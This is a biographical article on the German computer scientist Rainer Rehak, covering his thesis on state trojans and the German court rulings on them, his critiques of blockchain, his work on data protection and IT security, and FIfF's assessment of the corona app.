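# Rainer Rehak: computer scientist, Weizenbaum Institute researcher and FIfF activist

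## Studies in Berlin and Hong Kong and the thesis on state hacking, 2002 to 2013

Rainer Rehak is a German computer scientist who studies data protection, IT security and the effects of computing on society. He is a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and co-chairs FIfF, an association of computer professionals. His name comes up in German debates about surveillance laws and government data systems and, since 2021, about what artificial intelligence can do and who is responsible for it.

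FIfF, the Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung, is a forum of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility. Computer scientists in West Germany founded it in 1984 to oppose the military uses of computing, and its members have since also taken up surveillance and data protection. Universities and research bodies in Berlin and Potsdam set up the Weizenbaum Institute in 2017, with federal money, to study the digital society.

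Its namesake, Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), fled Berlin with his Jewish family in 1936 and became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by spotting keywords in a person's sentences and rephrasing the sentences as replies. In its best-known form it imitated a psychotherapist, and might answer a complaint about someone's mother with a question about their family. The program understood nothing, and Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He spent much of his later life criticizing his own discipline. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not let computers make certain decisions, even if computers could make them.

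From 2002 to 2012, Rehak studied computer science at Humboldt-Universität and philosophy at Freie Universität, and spent a period studying in Hong Kong. For part of that time he had a student job at the chair of Wolfgang Coy, whose group at Humboldt worked on computing in education and society. Coy was also the first examiner of his diploma thesis, which established Rehak's reputation in this field. In *Angezapft* ("Tapped"), Rehak (2011) asked whether German law on state hacking reflects what the software can and cannot do. The title page gives November 2011 for the original and July 2013 for the corrected version.

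### What the state wanted, and what the court allowed

The thesis deals with two measures in which an agency covertly installs software on someone's computer or phone. In a secret online search, the agency reads what is on the device. In source interception (Quellen-TKÜ), it may capture only ongoing communication, before encryption or after decryption. The German press calls the software for both a state trojan.

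As Rehak recounts, the interior minister Wolfgang Schäuble argued from 2006 that the state needed to hack suspects' computers because encryption increasingly left officers with unreadable data when they seized a disk or tapped a line. They had to reach the data "before encryption or after decryption, that is, on the perpetrator's computer". Some suspects also kept their data on servers elsewhere, where a house search would not find it. The domestic intelligence service had been carrying out online searches since 2005 under a secret instruction.

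In December 2006 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia gave its own intelligence service an explicit power to do this, and the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) struck it down in February 2008. The court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* (2008) set out a new fundamental right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. Agencies may infiltrate a system only if facts point to a specific danger to an exceptionally significant interest, such as life, limb or liberty.

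But the judges held that the new right would not apply if technical precautions and legal rules could ensure that the software captured only ongoing communication. Only the older secrecy of telecommunications would then apply, under which surveillance is easier to justify. Rehak complains that the court did not address whether such a limit could be built, and he spends most of the thesis trying to answer that question.

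Rehak could draw on a real case. In 2009 Bavarian police covertly installed software on a pharmaceuticals dealer's laptop during an airport check. The local court in Landshut had allowed them to monitor his encrypted internet calls but expressly forbidden them to collect anything else. The software also sent the police a screenshot every 30 seconds while his browser was active. In January 2011 a higher court in Landshut ruled that the screenshots were unlawful, because an email is not yet communication while its writer can still change or delete it. That October the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, analysed several samples of interception software and showed that the form the police used could be turned into software for a full search.

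One could put all this down to a badly built product. Rehak's claim was stronger: no product could have been built well enough.

### From purpose to architecture

Rehak needed a way to analyse software whose makers keep it secret, and he describes his method in *Angezapft* (Rehak, 2013), a summary of the thesis for FIfF's journal. He collected what ministers, agencies and other participants had said the software was for and turned their statements into requirements, including things that must not happen. Computers of a given architecture allow certain functions only in certain ways, so the requirements determine many of the software's technical properties. He then examined this reconstructed program for limits and side effects and compared the result with the conditions of the 2008 judgment.

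Rehak reasons that because the search must stay secret, the software has to hide from the user and from antivirus programs. To do that, it needs the privileges of the operating system itself, which let it do anything on the machine. Searching also leaves traces that the software has to remove, so it must write to the system as well as read from it. The requirement of secrecy therefore leads to total control of the suspect's computer, even if nobody asked for that control.

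The move from this to a legal conclusion depends on a premise in the thesis's foreword. Rehak argues there that the freedoms of different people conflict with each other, and that security only ever means the security of freedom. He therefore rejects the usual idea of weighing security against freedom. On this view, a state cannot justify restricting someone's freedom merely because it cannot control its own tools. A reader who values security in its own right could accept all the thesis's technical findings and still support the searches.

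### The four findings

Rehak argues that nobody can ensure or prove that the software keeps to a limited function. Technicians assemble it for each case, so they cannot test it properly beforehand. It must accept updates, which can change what it does. It also runs on someone else's machine, where it can protect neither its integrity nor its secrets, so any log it keeps of its activity is only as trustworthy as that machine. He concludes that the highest legal hurdle must always apply, whatever the court order permits.

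The same weakness affects most of what the search finds. If an agency, and perhaps others, had write access to a computer, an examiner cannot rule out that somebody planted or altered a file. Rehak therefore argues that data has evidential value only if it has an intrinsic link to a person, as a photograph of someone does but a text file on their disk does not. The exception for photographs is weaker now that anyone can generate a convincing one. He concedes that the 2008 judges still saw some informational value in the finds, which might well be enough for an investigator looking for leads.

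His third finding is that software cannot reliably separate communication from other data. Suppose a woman writes a letter on her laptop, encrypts it with a program such as PGP and saves it. If she emails the file, a tap on the line captures only encrypted text, so the interception software has to copy the letter before she encrypts it. At that moment there is no communication. She may later send the letter, keep it as a diary entry or delete it, and nothing on the laptop shows which she will do. The software may therefore be copying a private note, which source interception must not touch. To check whether the contents of a folder or screen are being sent to someone, it would need a comprehensive view of the system, which source interception may not collect either. Rehak concludes that the two kinds of software have identical functions and that a lower hurdle for one of them cannot be justified.

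The example is strongest when encrypting and sending are separate acts. With an internet call or a messenger that encrypts a message as it is sent, there is only a keystroke between writing and sending, and an interception limited to that instant is at least conceivable. In the thesis, Rehak calls the separation "not sufficiently" solvable, but in the summary he calls it not solvable, "particularly" for encrypted data.

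The last finding concerns what German constitutional law calls the core of private life, which includes feelings, reflections and sexuality. People must be able to express these without fear that the state is listening, and the state may not intrude on them for any reason. Rehak argues that an online search practically always intrudes on this core, because people keep such things on their computers, and that no filter can prevent it. Software of the time searched text for strings of characters, not for meaning, and for many other kinds of data the agency had to store everything and examine it later.

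Taken strictly, this argument supports a stronger conclusion than Rehak draws. If the core is untouchable and every search touches it, a high hurdle is not enough and only a ban would work. Rehak's summary only demands that government and parliament correct their understanding of the measure. The news site netzpolitik.org, which published the thesis in August 2012, went further in the headline on its archive page *Remote Forensic Software*, concluding that laws cannot control state trojans, which must therefore be rejected on principle.

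FIfF gave the thesis its student prize in 2012, and netzpolitik.org quoted the prize jury when it later announced a book version. In the prize summary, Rehak wrote that neither pure computer scientists nor pure lawyers could do this kind of work. He thought people trained in both technology and its social setting had a duty to take part, since the state acts in their name too.

### The law of 2017 and the decisions of 2025

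In August 2017 parliament nevertheless wrote both measures into the code of criminal procedure, where neither had previously had an explicit basis. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Trojaner II* (2025), which later reviewed the provisions, reproduces their text, and parts of it seem to require things Rehak had declared impossible. Agencies must ensure by technical means that source interception captures only ongoing communication, or stored messages that they could have intercepted in transit since the date of the order. They may make only indispensable changes to the device, and must undo them automatically at the end as far as technology permits. In an online search they must also ensure, "as far as possible", that the software collects nothing from the core of private life.

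The law also kept the difference in legal requirements that Rehak had called unjustifiable. A court could order source interception for "serious" offences, for up to three months at a time. An online search required an "especially serious" offence and an order from a panel of the regional court, for one month at a time.

By then the agencies had a stronger case. The federal government told the court that practically all internet traffic was encrypted by default and that investigators generally could not read what an ordinary tap delivered. The federal prosecutor general called source interception one of the few measures that still produced usable communication data on organised crime. A police union said the law merely restored the access investigators had in the days of ordinary telephony. Courts ordered source interception in only 94 cases in 2022, and agencies carried it out in 49. heise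 online's *State Trojan ruling* reports that use rose again in 2023.

The court decided two cases on 24 June 2025. In the case on North Rhine-Westphalia's police law, the civil-rights group Digitalcourage argued, among other things, that nobody can technically confine the software to ongoing communication. The group lost, as heise online's *Constitutional Court* reports, and the state's police may keep using trojans to prevent serious crimes such as terrorism.

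The complainants in *Trojaner II*, who included lawyers and a journalist, had more success. The court voided source interception for a number of listed offences, those with a maximum sentence of three years or less, according to the official notice in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette (*Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). It also found the provision on online searches incompatible with the constitution, though on the formal ground that parliament had failed to name the secrecy of telecommunications as a right that the law restricts. That provision stays in force until parliament replaces it.

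The Bundesverfassungsgericht's reasoning matters more for Rehak's thesis than the result. The court now treats source interception as a very serious interference with both the secrecy of telecommunications and the right to the integrity of one's own IT system, which largely closes the loophole left in 2008. The judges also required that the offences be especially serious, a standard parliament had reserved for online searches. This is close to what Rehak demanded in 2011, at least on the gravity of the crime, but the two measures still have separate rules on who may order them and for how long.

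His technical arguments were much less successful. The complainants made nearly all of them, and the court dismissed them as insufficiently argued. On the claim that no one can limit the software, the judges distinguished between limiting the data the software could reach and limiting the data officers get to see, which the complainants had not done. Rehak's argument is about the first. A program with full control of a phone may still forward only the messages, and that might be enough if the legal limit concerns what officers see. The judges added that the complainants had not seriously disputed the factual claim that a limit is possible. The prosecutor general and the association of criminal investigators had both told the court that it is.

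None of this refutes Rehak, since the court found the argument badly made but did not find it false. Several authorities said the delay between order and interception, often days or weeks, came from the need to adapt the software to the particular device, which supports his premise that every installation is a special case. His point about proof also remains largely unanswered. The Chaos Computer Club and the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a group that litigates on fundamental rights, asked for an independent check of the source code. The judges found that nobody had shown that the constitution requires such a check, and pointed to the ordering court's duty to form its own judgment. It is hard to see how a local judge could do that for spyware.

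On evidence, the Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted much of the technical description. It agreed that agencies have access to the whole system for a long time and could alter its contents, knowingly or not, and that it can be hard to show that data are authentic. But it rejected the conclusion that the measure was therefore unsuitable. A measure is constitutionally suitable if it can help at all, and the complainants had not shown that a criminal court, with an expert's help, could never base part of a conviction on such data. Rehak's phrase "no evidential value" was too strong for a system in which judges weigh evidence freely.

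Under a long-standing rule, agencies may never target the core of private life or use anything from it, but during collection they need only avoid it as far as is practicable. Much of the protection can come afterwards, through deletion and a ban on use. The rule does not contradict Rehak's finding, but it means the finding has no legal consequences. The judges considered one objection in full, that the law does not require agencies to break off live surveillance when it turns intimate, but the complainants did not succeed on it.

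Changes in technology have since affected two of the findings. The letter that may never be sent now often leaves the laptop anyway, because the device copies it to a cloud server in the background. Source interception covers all data going in and out of a device, including cloud traffic; the federal data protection commissioner spoke of a person's "communication with themselves". The line Rehak thought software could not draw therefore matters less today, which disadvantages the person under surveillance. His remark that software cannot evaluate most data automatically is also out of date. The German Journalists' Association told the court that generative AI can now do this and produce the most intimate personality profiles in the process.

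Rehak had also warned that state hacking harms people other than its targets. He wrote that a state that hacks needs security holes to stay open, feeds the black market in them, and will find it hard to keep its credibility on IT security. Documents that netzpolitik.org later published support his warning about credibility, showing that the federal office for IT security had contributed source code to the police trojan while publicly denying any cooperation. On security holes, the Federal Constitutional Court (2021) recognised in a case about Baden-Württemberg's police law that the state has a duty to protect IT systems, but it dismissed the complaint. The same objection failed again in 2025 because the complainants had not shown that existing law as a whole falls short.

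Since July 2021, all 19 federal and state intelligence agencies have been allowed to use state trojans for an extended form of source interception. heise online's *State Trojans* reports that the Constitutional Court declined to hear the GFF's complaint against this power, and that the group has gone to the European Court of Human Rights. A Bundestag paper notes that the governing coalition of CDU, CSU and SPD agreed to extend the use of the trojans further, for instance in the law on the federal police.

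## Research on data protection and IT security at the Weizenbaum Institute

Rehak had joined the Weizenbaum Institute by December 2018, when he introduced himself as a researcher there in *Was schützt eigentlich der Datenschutz?*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress. His staff page at the institute, *Rainer Rehak*, lists him as a doctoral researcher until 14 September 2022, in the groups "Responsibility and the Internet of Things" and "Quantification and Social Regulation". He has since been an associate researcher in the groups "Digitalization, Sustainability, and Participation" and "Technology, Power and Domination". He is also associated with the Berlin Social Science Center (WZB), one of the institute's seven partner institutions.

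He did his doctorate at another partner, the Technische Universität Berlin. In 2019 he described the topic as ways to build democratic principles into IT systems and safeguard them. By 2022 it had become "systemic IT security and societal data protection". The institute's page still listed the doctorate as unfinished in April 2026, but according to Bits & Bäume's *Rainer Rehak* (2026), a speaker profile for a June conference on digitalisation and sustainability, he has completed it. The profile gives no title or date for the thesis.

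### Can a blockchain replace a bank?

One of his first publications at the institute attacked the enthusiasm for blockchain at the time. A short version appeared in the WZB's magazine in September 2018, and a longer one, *Die Blockchain* (2018), appeared in FIfF's journal. He wrote an English version, *A trustless society?* (2024), in 2019 and posted it online five years later.

A bank keeps the record of who owns what, and its customers have to trust it. *Karl Marx and the Blockchain* (2020) quotes Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, who saw the root problem of ordinary money in "all the trust that's required to make it work". A blockchain instead spreads the record over many computers, which gather new transactions into blocks. Each block carries a cryptographic reference to the previous one, so anyone who alters an old block breaks the chain after it. In Bitcoin, the computers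 compete to solve a puzzle, and about every ten minutes one of them succeeds, adds the next block and collects a reward. To rewrite old blocks, a cheat would need more computing power than all the others combined.

Rehak argues that this design redistributes power but does not eliminate it. The race is based on the assumption that competitors are roughly equal, but it rewards whoever has the most computing power, and nothing in the system keeps the competitors equal. By the estimates he used, a single Chinese company, Bitmain, controlled 50 to 60 percent of Bitcoin's computing power. He adds that a network can be decentralised in the technical sense even if one organisation runs 90 percent of the machines.

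Rehak thought the scope for manipulation was limited to acts such as delaying or suppressing payments, but a miner with most of the computing power could also reverse its own recent payments. However, much of the power attributed to one company belonged to miners who had pooled their machines and could move them elsewhere.

The record on a blockchain is also less permanent than it looks. In 2016 a hacker took about a third of the money in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Some users wanted to undo the theft, while others insisted that the record must never change. Ethereum split into two chains, one of which reversed the theft. Rehak asks who the legislature is if code is law. People had to settle the matter by argument, although the technology was supposed to make that unnecessary.

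A blockchain also cannot check whether what people enter in it is true. If someone reports a damaged house to an insurer, the chain permanently stores the claim even if it is false. Most people also do not want to guard their own digital money, so they leave it with an exchange, which is in effect a bank. The 2022 collapse of FTX, an exchange that had secretly lent out its customers' deposits, supported Rehak's point.

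Blockchain's more careful defenders no longer call it "trustless". *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book on using blockchain to govern communities, concedes that the record stays fixed only while the people who run the network choose not to change it, and calls the result "distributed trust". De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers distinguish trust in people from confidence that a system will behave predictably. They argue that a blockchain can raise confidence in the record, but its users still have to trust whoever governs the network.

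This reply is strongest where the existing institution is bad. Rehak compares blockchains with banks and notaries under democratic control, although his own account begins with the banks' failure in 2008. Someone whose central bank has ruined the currency has no such alternative. platform.coop's *Visions of a Techno-Leviathan* suggests that in fragile countries where nobody trusts the central vote-counters, a network of citizens could hold the record of the votes. But a shared record cannot show whether a voter was entitled to vote or acted under pressure, so this case has the same problem as the insurer's. The defenders have a better case on splits, because unhappy bank customers cannot do what the two Ethereum camps did and start a rival with a copy of the books.

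Rehak's conclusion goes further than his argument. In the abstract he calls for a halt to blockchain research, but in the closing pages he would keep public research for a few specialised technical uses. One of his reasons, the enormous use of resources, has also weakened, because Ethereum gave up mining in 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99 percent. Ethereum now selects who adds blocks largely by how much money they have deposited, so his complaint about who holds power still applies, though that power now comes from wealth rather than computing power.

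### Data protection as a limit on power

His account of data protection also starts from powerful organisations. In the subtitle of the 2018 talk, he told data protection advocates to stop speaking of individual privacy. He gave an updated version, *Was schützt der Datenschutz?* ("What does data protection protect?"), in Berlin in September 2025, and gave the term "data protection" a "worst name award". Data protection protects people and society from the harm that data processing can do, not the data itself, just as sun cream does not protect the sun.

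In Rehak's view, that harm comes mainly from whoever processes the data. IT security, which people often confuse with data protection, defends an organisation against outside attackers. A company could have flawless IT security and still use what it knows about its customers against them. For this distinction, Rehak cites Pohle's doctoral thesis on the history and theory of data protection, *Datenschutz und Technikgestaltung* (2018).

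Rehak finds "privacy" too narrow because it suggests a place people can retreat to. But people often cannot retreat. Most employees in Germany cannot opt out of the state pension fund, and someone whose friends all use WhatsApp can hardly avoid it. He argues that people stay free only if there are limits to what organisations know about them.

Rehak also uses the pension fund to show that data protection doesn't always mean collecting less data. The fund needs decades of earnings records to calculate a pension, and a missing year could cost the pensioner money, so data protection has to limit what the fund can do with the records. Rehak works with six protection goals, which he listed in *Six years after Snowden* (2019), a talk on the mass surveillance that the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed. For the pension fund, transparency means that insured people can see what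 data the fund holds and how it uses them, and intervenability means that they can have mistakes corrected. Non-linkability means that nobody can merge the earnings records with, say, medical files. The other three goals, confidentiality, integrity and availability, come from IT security, but Rehak applies them for the benefit of the insured person. In 2020, he co-wrote FIfF's assessment of the corona apps, which applied this kind of analysis while the apps were still being planned.

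In the 2025 talk, he also rejects four other common beliefs. To those who find data protection too complicated, he replies that every duty of an organisation is a right of the people concerned, and that the rules for making medicines are complicated too. To those who say they have nothing to hide, he points out that Facebook data has been used against women who had abortions in the United States. He adds that data about some people allows inferences about others, and that protection, like a dam, has to be in place before the danger arises. Against the claim that data protection stops innovation, he notes that California and China have such laws too, and that engineers can design smart electricity meters that keep a household's habits private. The meters are a better argument than the foreign laws, which are weak evidence because they show only that other places accept any resulting loss of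 innovation.

Rehak also rejects the belief that data protection means individual consent. He calls "I have read the terms and conditions" the biggest lie on the internet, and objects that consent makes each person assess risks that only the organisation understands. His position conflicts with a common view in Germany. Federrath (2018), a computer scientist in Hamburg, defines data protection as the individual's right to "informational self-determination". The Federal Constitutional Court established that right in a 1983 ruling on a national census, reasoning that people who cannot tell what others know about them are less free to plan and decide. *Practical Cybersecurity Ethics* (2023) lists the eight rights that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals, including the rights to see, correct, erase and transfer their data.

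An advantage of individual rights is that people can go to court over them. If consent counts for less, someone else must decide which processing is acceptable. This may be parliament, which is responsible for some of the largest databases in the country, or the company itself, because EU law lets firms process data without consent where they judge that their "legitimate interests" prevail. Rehak advises organisations to rely on legal grounds other than consent, which include legitimate interests.

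The two views overlap more than his titles suggest. Federrath also holds that data protection protects people, the judges of 1983 worried about the social order as well as the individual, and Rehak defends the rights to see and erase one's data. The main disagreement is over cases that no individual can control, such as the "anonymous" AI model, another of Rehak's examples. Suppose volunteers let a company anonymise their health data and train a model on them, and an insurer buys the model to guess which applicants will fall ill. The model may contain no personal data, in which case the law does not cover its sale. Although the volunteers agreed to all of this, the consequences fall on the applicants, who had no say in it.

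Rehak would therefore ask whether the content, purpose or result of the processing concerns people. He borrows this test from a 2007 opinion by European data protection authorities, who used it to define personal data. Existing law offers some protection here, because a guess about a named applicant is personal data and the applicant can demand to see it, but by then the insurer already has the model. The example also shows why Rehak, in *What does data protection actually protect?* (2022), rejected "data ownership" and "individual data sovereignty" as solutions.

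### Systemic IT security

Rehak takes a similar approach to IT security, which has traditionally focused on whether a particular owner's system is safe. In *Towards Systemic IT Security*, a 2025 conference paper, he argues that this individualistic view fails once almost everything is connected. He wants to combine IT security with cyber security research, which covers the wider political and social effects.

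He relies on two incidents. In 2016 criminals used the Mirai malware to take over internet-connected cameras and video recorders, and flooded the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 665 gigabits of data per second. Rehak noted in the 2019 talk that the hijacked devices probably kept working, so their owners had little reason to notice or care. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked about 300,000 computers in four days and demanded ransom, hitting hospitals, railways and phone companies. It exploited a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had probably known about and kept for its own use, until outsiders obtained the agency's tools and published them.

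The paper proposes seven dimensions for judging a security measure: problem scope, impact, timing, fairness, effective responsibility, resilience and complication. It also adds a protection goal, "intention and expectation alignment", to the three classic ones. A television that reports its owner's viewing habits to the manufacturer would meet the classic goals, since nobody has broken in and everything works as built, but it does not do what the owner expects. Rehak therefore wants security analysts to count manufacturers and service operators among the possible threats. Parts of the approach resemble other work. *On IT-Infrastructure security as a complex, not necessarily complicated, task* (2014), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, treated infrastructure security as a problem of complex systems, and Eckhardt, Feist and colleagues (2026), in *Für eine multitemporale Bestimmung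 von Cybersicherheit*, make time central to their definition of cyber security.

Suppose the German police find a flaw in a phone's operating system that would let them install the kind of software Rehak examined in *Angezapft*. If they think only of their own task, they will ask how many cases the flaw could help them solve. To assess scope and impact, they must also consider every other phone with the same flaw and the services that depend on those phones. Timing matters because each month they keep the flaw secret gives someone else longer to find or steal it. Fairness matters because the harm could fall on a clinic abroad that gains nothing from the investigation. Only the manufacturer can repair the flaw, and it cannot take effective responsibility for doing so unless someone tells it about the flaw.

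Most of these considerations favour disclosure, as Rehak did in 2019. He argued that the NSA's "nobody but us" doctrine, which assumed that only the agency could exploit certain flaws, no longer worked because a large grey market trades in them. He also argued that a state can make this kind of weapon useless everywhere by getting the flaw repaired, which it cannot do with nuclear or chemical weapons. FIfF and the Chaos Computer Club had called for a legal duty to disclose in 2017, as sicherheitspolitik-blog's *Cyber Sicherheitskultur* records.

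The police would answer that they have crimes to solve and that other states will keep stockpiling security flaws. The seven headings do not settle how much solving a murder should count against a risk to strangers. WannaCry is also a less clear-cut example because Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, and many victims had not installed it. An earlier warning from the NSA would have given them more time, but poor maintenance caused much of the damage. Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club told Lüber (2026), in *Security means to reduce vulnerability*, that solid IT skills can resolve most such problems.

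Rehak argues that the market does not reward good IT security, just as it does not produce hygiene or road safety on its own. In 2019 he therefore called for stricter laws and for making software companies liable. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted by the EU in 2024, partly does this by making manufacturers responsible for security updates, but it does not oblige state agencies to report the flaws they find.

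## FIfF, expert testimony and public campaigns

Rehak does much of his political work through FIfF, which gave him its student prize in 2012. At a meeting in Bremen on 24 November 2019, its members elected him deputy chair by 30 votes to 2, according to FIfF-Kommunikation's *Mitgliederversammlung (MV) des FIfF* (2020). Two years later, in Munich, he stood unopposed and won 24 of 28 votes, according to FIfF-Kommunikation's *Mitgliederversammlung des FIfF* (2022). The Weizenbaum Institute now lists him as FIfF's co-chair and a member of its student prize jury. He also helps run the computing and ethics group of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computer science society, and sits on the programme committee of the Chaos Communication Congress.

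### An assessment of an app that did not yet exist

FIfF's best-known work during his time on the board concerned the German corona app. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, whoever is responsible for a risky data system must study the risks to people's rights before starting it, and plan measures against them. In early April 2020 nobody had published a complete study of this kind for the planned app, and it was unclear who would be responsible for the app. Several FIfF members therefore wrote one together, as Bock, Kühne and colleagues (2020) recall in *Die Grenze der App ist nicht die Grenze der Verarbeitung*. The first version of their *Data Protection Impact Assessment for the Corona App* (2020) came out on 14 April.

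Rehak wrote the assessment with Kirsten Bock, a lawyer who works in data protection supervision; Christian Ricardo Kühne; Rainer Mühlhoff; Měto R. Ost; and Jörg Pohle, whose doctoral thesis Rehak draws on. The names are in alphabetical order, so Rehak's place at the end doesn't indicate how much he contributed. According to his author's note in the German original, *Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung für die Corona-App* (2020), he is also active in Amnesty International. On 5 May he presented the assessment in Berlin with Mühlhoff and Bock, according to Mühlhoff's page *netzpolitischer abend* (2020).

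A contact-tracing app uses Bluetooth to record which phones have been close together. Each phone broadcasts a string of characters that changes regularly and stores the strings it receives from phones nearby. When someone tests positive, their phone uploads data to a server so that the people they met can receive a warning.

Bock and colleagues compared three designs. In a centralised system such as Singapore's TraceTogether, the server determines whom an infected person has met and sends out the warnings, and its operator can identify every user. In a fully decentralised design, which Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club had outlined, an infected person's phone uploads only the strings it has sent, and all other phones download them and look for matches. DP-3T, a European research project, also matched strings on the phones but let users donate their contact histories to epidemiologists.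 Bock and colleagues mainly assessed the fully decentralised design because it interfered least with people's rights, although it could not support epidemiological research.

As in *Angezapft*, Rehak was analysing software he could not inspect, this time because it was unfinished. The group assumed the software had a single purpose, warning people who might have caught the virus, and followed the data through every step, including the test and the server. They then asked who might misuse the data, beginning with the operator. To rate the risk of each attack and list countermeasures, they used the Standard Data Protection Model, with which German data protection authorities translate legal requirements into technical and organisational ones.

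### Risks that remained

Even in the decentralised designs, the operator can work out who has the virus. The uploaded strings are meaningless in themselves, but they arrive from an internet address, and only infected people upload anything. DP-3T's developers did not intend the server to log these addresses, but the group wanted to know what would prevent an operator from doing so.

The group also claimed that a DP-3T operator could uncover contacts between infected people, which might interest police looking for a suspect's accomplices. This is doubtful, because a server that receives only the strings a phone has sent has no record of which phones picked them up, unless users donate their histories. Rehak, Kühne and Bock (2022), in *Analysis and Constructive Criticism of the Official Data Protection Impact Assessment*, themselves write that the German app's server could not create a contact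 history.

Bluetooth signals also pass through walls, so the app might register a contact between neighbours in separate flats, or between a pedestrian and someone on the ground floor. It might then send people into quarantine needlessly, perhaps several times in a row. None of the proposed systems let people contest a warning, and the group rated this risk very high.

Google might even learn which people without the app had been near infected users. It emerged in 2018 that Android phones with certain location settings record nearby Bluetooth signals and send them to the company. If they also recorded the app's strings, Google could compare these with the published strings of infected users. This attack was added to the paper on 24 April. The paper presented no evidence that it was happening, but rated the risk very high because the phones already had the necessary technology.

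They also called voluntary use of the app an illusion. A newspaper commentary had already proposed easing restrictions for people who wore a mask and used the app, and employers might let in only those who could show they had it. People without a smartphone, many of them already disadvantaged, could not have complied.

They recommend that parliament give the app its own legal basis instead of relying on consent, and that nobody should have to show the app to anyone else. A body with no interest in the data should run the server, and the law should protect that body from having to hand data over, even to security agencies. Uploads should go through an anonymising network such as Tor, and the source code should be public. It should be impossible to calculate one string from another or from a common seed, so that nobody can tell which strings belong to the same person. Users should be able to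 withdraw a mistaken infection report and contest a warning.

To prevent false reports, the group suggested that doctors give patients half of an upload code at the test and the other half by telephone if the result was positive. An outsider who listened in on the call would have only half the code.

Finally, an independent body should examine the whole system before the launch, including the phones' operating systems. If it could not rule out that Google or Apple might match contacts with infected people, the project should end. Applied strictly, this condition would probably have prevented any app on ordinary phones, because the companies did not let outsiders inspect everything. It also takes no account of how many infections an app might prevent.

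### What the government and the developers took up

The government opted for a decentralised app later that April. It is hard to say how much FIfF influenced this decision. On 10 April, four days before the assessment came out, Apple and Google had announced an interface for decentralised apps. It would not let an app extract the strings a phone had received, so a centralised app could not have used it.

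The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, released the Corona-Warn-App on 16 June 2020. The app's source code was public, and Rehak and colleagues call the system technically outstanding. Bock also told Dachwitz (2020), in *Risiken und Maßnahmen nicht ausreichend dargelegt*, that much had gone well. But T-Systems and SAP, which prepared the official impact assessment, published it only the day before the launch. By the critics' count, it appeared ten hours before the launch, too late to influence the design.

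Two weeks later the six FIfF authors published a critique, *Analyse und konstruktive Kritik der offiziellen Datenschutzfolgenabschätzung der Corona-Warn-App* (2020). Rehak and colleagues later summarised their objections, which were that the official assessment covered the app but not the whole process, and barely considered the operator as a possible attacker. The Robert Koch Institute planned to delete IP addresses immediately, so that they could be linked to a person only for a "technical second". The critics replied that this second was the most sensitive moment in the whole process, and that a promise to delete the addresses was not a safeguard.

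They also thought the official assessment contradicted itself. It cited the significant share of the population without a suitable smartphone as evidence that nobody would be forced to use the app, and the large share with one as evidence that the app would work. Both can be true, for instance if four in five people own such a phone. A better objection was that people were under pressure to install the app, because users who received a warning could get a test without symptoms and other people could not.

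The official assessment relied on Apple's and Google's descriptions of a framework that nobody else could inspect, on the grounds that people who use these phones have already accepted the risks. Rehak and colleagues object that this framework served only contact tracing, and that the government was responsible for dealing with its risks because it had chosen the framework as part of the app. They argue that the government should at least have insisted on seeing the source code.

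The critics themselves said that the official assessment had improved "immensely" by early 2022. It covered the whole process and treated the operator as a possible attacker, but it still lacked adequate safeguards against Apple and Google. The government had met the demands for a decentralised design and public source code, but still no law settled who was responsible for the app. The developers also did not follow the advice on seeds. Infected users' phones uploaded a seed for each day, which other phones could use to calculate all of that day's strings.

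The federal government never made the app compulsory. From 2021 many venues demanded proof of vaccination, recovery or a test, which the app could store, but a paper certificate was enough. The group's warning about the police came true with a different app. In Mainz, police investigating a man's fatal fall obtained the details of other restaurant guests from Luca, a private check-in app that stored visits on central servers, although the law forbade this. The case supports the group's view that legal limits need technical barriers to enforce them.

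### Bits & Bäume

Rehak worked with digital-rights and environmental organisations to start Bits & Bäume ("bits and trees"), a conference series on digitalisation and sustainability. The first conference took place in Berlin in November 2018 and the second in autumn 2022. He sits on its steering committee, and the programme for the June 2026 Bits & Bäume summit lists him as a founding member. On 6 June he gave a short talk there on AI in warfare. He then joined the closing panel on strategies for an ecological and just future, with Marina Köhn, an expert on green IT at the federal environment agency, and the sociologist Melanie Jaeger-Erben.

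In the Goethe-Institut interview *The government seems to want to demonstrate its ability to act*, he explained how the two causes fit together. He said people could have a future of ever more consumption and better targeted advertising, or one with intact nature and fundamental rights for all, which would need far less data. He sees no conflict between progress and data protection because he counts only what improves everyone's life as progress. But this settles the matter by definition. The corona app that FIfF preferred ruled out epidemiological research, which might also have improved people's lives.

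### Expert evidence

The Weizenbaum Institute describes Rehak as an expert witness for parliaments and courts, such as the Bundestag and the Federal Constitutional Court. His author's note in FIfF's 2020 assessment says the same, but neither source gives a hearing, case or date.

Organisations that want to advise lawmakers often get very little time. In their annual review in FIfF-Kommunikation, Rehak and FIfF's chair, Stefan Hügel, recall that in December 2020 ministries gave associations 28 hours to comment on a 108-page draft IT security law and two days for a 465-page telecommunications bill. FIfF and other organisations protested in an open letter.

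### Police data and chat control

In the Goethe-Institut interview, Rehak also opposed the security package that the federal government proposed after a man stabbed three people to death in Solingen in August 2024. The package would have let the police search the internet for faces, analyse their own data with software, and use that data to train AI. Rehak called this an "unprecedented merging of police databases" and doubted that it would have prevented the attack.

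"Unprecedented" is too strong, since police in Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia already used software from the American company Palantir to search across their databases. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the rules in Hesse and Hamburg as too loose, but did not object to such analysis in principle. Rehak also said that almost all types of crime were declining, but police recorded 5.5 percent more crime in 2023 than in 2022, and 8.6 percent more violent crime.

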